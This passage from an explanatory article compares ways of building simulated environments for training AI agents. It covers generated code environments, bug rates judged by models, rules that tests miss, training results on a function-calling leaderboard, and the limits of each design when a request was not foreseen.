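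        self.items[name] = self.items.get(name, 0) + n

    def remove(self, name, n):
        self.items[name] -= n

    def apply_coupon(self, code):
        self.coupon = code

    def total(self):
        full = sum(PRICES[name] * n for name, n in self.items.items())
        return full * 0.9 if self.coupon == "TEN" else full
```

This program gives the right answers for all five commands in the earlier session, and it would be just as reliable after a million commands. But it has a bug. If a customer with one mug, one lamp and the coupon removes five mugs, the cart contains minus four mugs and the total is minus $1.80. The bug produces the same result every time, so a developer can find it and fix it once.

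*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) generates environments in this form. A model plans the state, rules and tools, then writes a Python class whose attributes hold the state and whose methods are the tools. One model tests the class with 100 tool calls, some deliberately invalid, and another checks the replies and state changes against the code. The researchers discarded any environment that passed fewer than 85 per cent of these checks and kept 191. Each cost about a dollar to build, and testing accounted for three-quarters of that. Conventional development can take far longer. Chuang and colleagues cite AppWorld, which took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code.

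In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 environments that store their state in databases and average nearly 2,000 lines of code each. They had two models inspect 100 of these environments and compare them with EnvScaler's.

| Judge and measure | *Agent World Model* | EnvScaler |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1: environments with bugs | 74% | 88% |
| GPT-5.1: tasks that bugs made impossible | 14% | 57% |
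| Claude Sonnet 4.5: environments with bugs | 83% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: tasks that bugs made impossible | 12% | 47% |

The researchers were comparing their own system with a competitor's, but according to both judges, most environments in each collection had bugs. When the researchers manually checked their own environments, they attributed 44 per cent of the bugs to unusual inputs, like the five mugs above, and 14 per cent to operations that broke the database's rules.

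#### Tests that miss a decisive rule

Generated code can also pass every test and still lack an important rule. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied a small war game in which the side with more material wins if play reaches a move limit. This rule decided only 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of the games between competent players.

A model that wrote the game's code from incomplete instructions left the rule out. The code could still pass a test on random games, and it was right about at least 98 per cent of the positions reached in competent play. In 4,800 games, a player that planned with the incomplete rules scored 40.4 per cent against an opponent that had the correct ones. When both players had the correct rules, the score was 49.5 per cent.

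If a rule affects a share $q$ of random games, a test of $N$ games misses it with probability

$$(1-q)^N$$

With $q = 0.025$, a test of 20 games misses the rule 60 per cent of the time, and a test of 200 misses it less than 1 per cent. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version didn't infer the missing rule even when Aguilar Martín added examples that depended on it. Completing the written instructions worked better than adding examples.

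Text games show a similar gap. *Agent2World* (2025) reports that in one set of games a model wrote in a single attempt, all had the required objects and 94 per cent had the required actions, but players could win only 14 per cent. *ByteSized32Refactored* (2025) found that more rounds of revision produced more games that started and ran properly, though a game can run without errors and still be impossible to win.

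#### Code compared with a simulator as a training ground

Wang and colleagues also trained agents in their coded environments and compared them with agents trained on the same tasks with GPT-5 simulating the tools. The table gives overall scores on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard for agents with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

| Agent's training | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as simulator | 55.5 | 52.5 | 67.7 |
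| Code, reward based on the transcript | 51.9 | 55.5 | 65.4 |
| Code, reward also based on the database | 64.5 | 65.9 | 70.2 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage of code to its consistent state. Their results suggest that an important benefit of storing the state outside the model may be more specific: a program can check whether the agent did what it was supposed to do. When the reward depended only on the transcript, code did about as well as the simulator. The clear improvement came when the judge could also see what the agent had changed in the database. On the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks, where consistency should matter most, code and simulator differed by at most about three points.

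### Requests that nobody foresaw

All these designs work best when someone has decided in advance what belongs in the state. But a customer in the simulated shop might type "wrap the lamp as a gift", which neither the rules nor the code cover.

| Design | Likely result |
|---|---|
| State printed in every reply | The model agrees, adds gift wrapping to the printout and has to keep copying it |
| Record that a model updates | The model agrees, and a new entry appears if the format allows one |
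| Changes checked against a schema | The program rejects the new entry. With Trace2Env's reported settings, the customer still sees the model's reply, but only the session's memory contains the gift wrapping |
| Generated code | The customer gets an error, because the code has no such command |

The more firmly a design controls the state, the less it can do with this request for gift wrapping. Returning an error may be right if the real shop doesn't offer gift wrapping, but if it does, the error is as unfaithful as inventing a service the shop lacks.

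*Agent World Model* shows how such gaps arise. For each application, a model first writes ten tasks, and the system then creates only the tables and tools those tasks need. The system leaves out logging in, so agents trained there can't practise recovering from an expired password. Song and colleagues note that EnvScaler doesn't simulate network delays and offers little support for open environments such as web search. Even if a schema stores the search results a user has already seen, it can't supply the pages a new search should find.

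Developers often use a language model because it can respond to situations nobody planned for. If they can list every command and its effects, ordinary code is cheaper to run and more reliable. If they can safely run the real software, they may not need a simulation.

A mixed design can use code for the parts with clear rules and a model for the rest. In a text adventure, a program could track who has the card and whether the gate is open, while a model writes what the guard says. The model's text can still be inconsistent with the program's state. If the guard promises to leave the gate open overnight and the program has no place to record a promise, the player will come back to find it locked.
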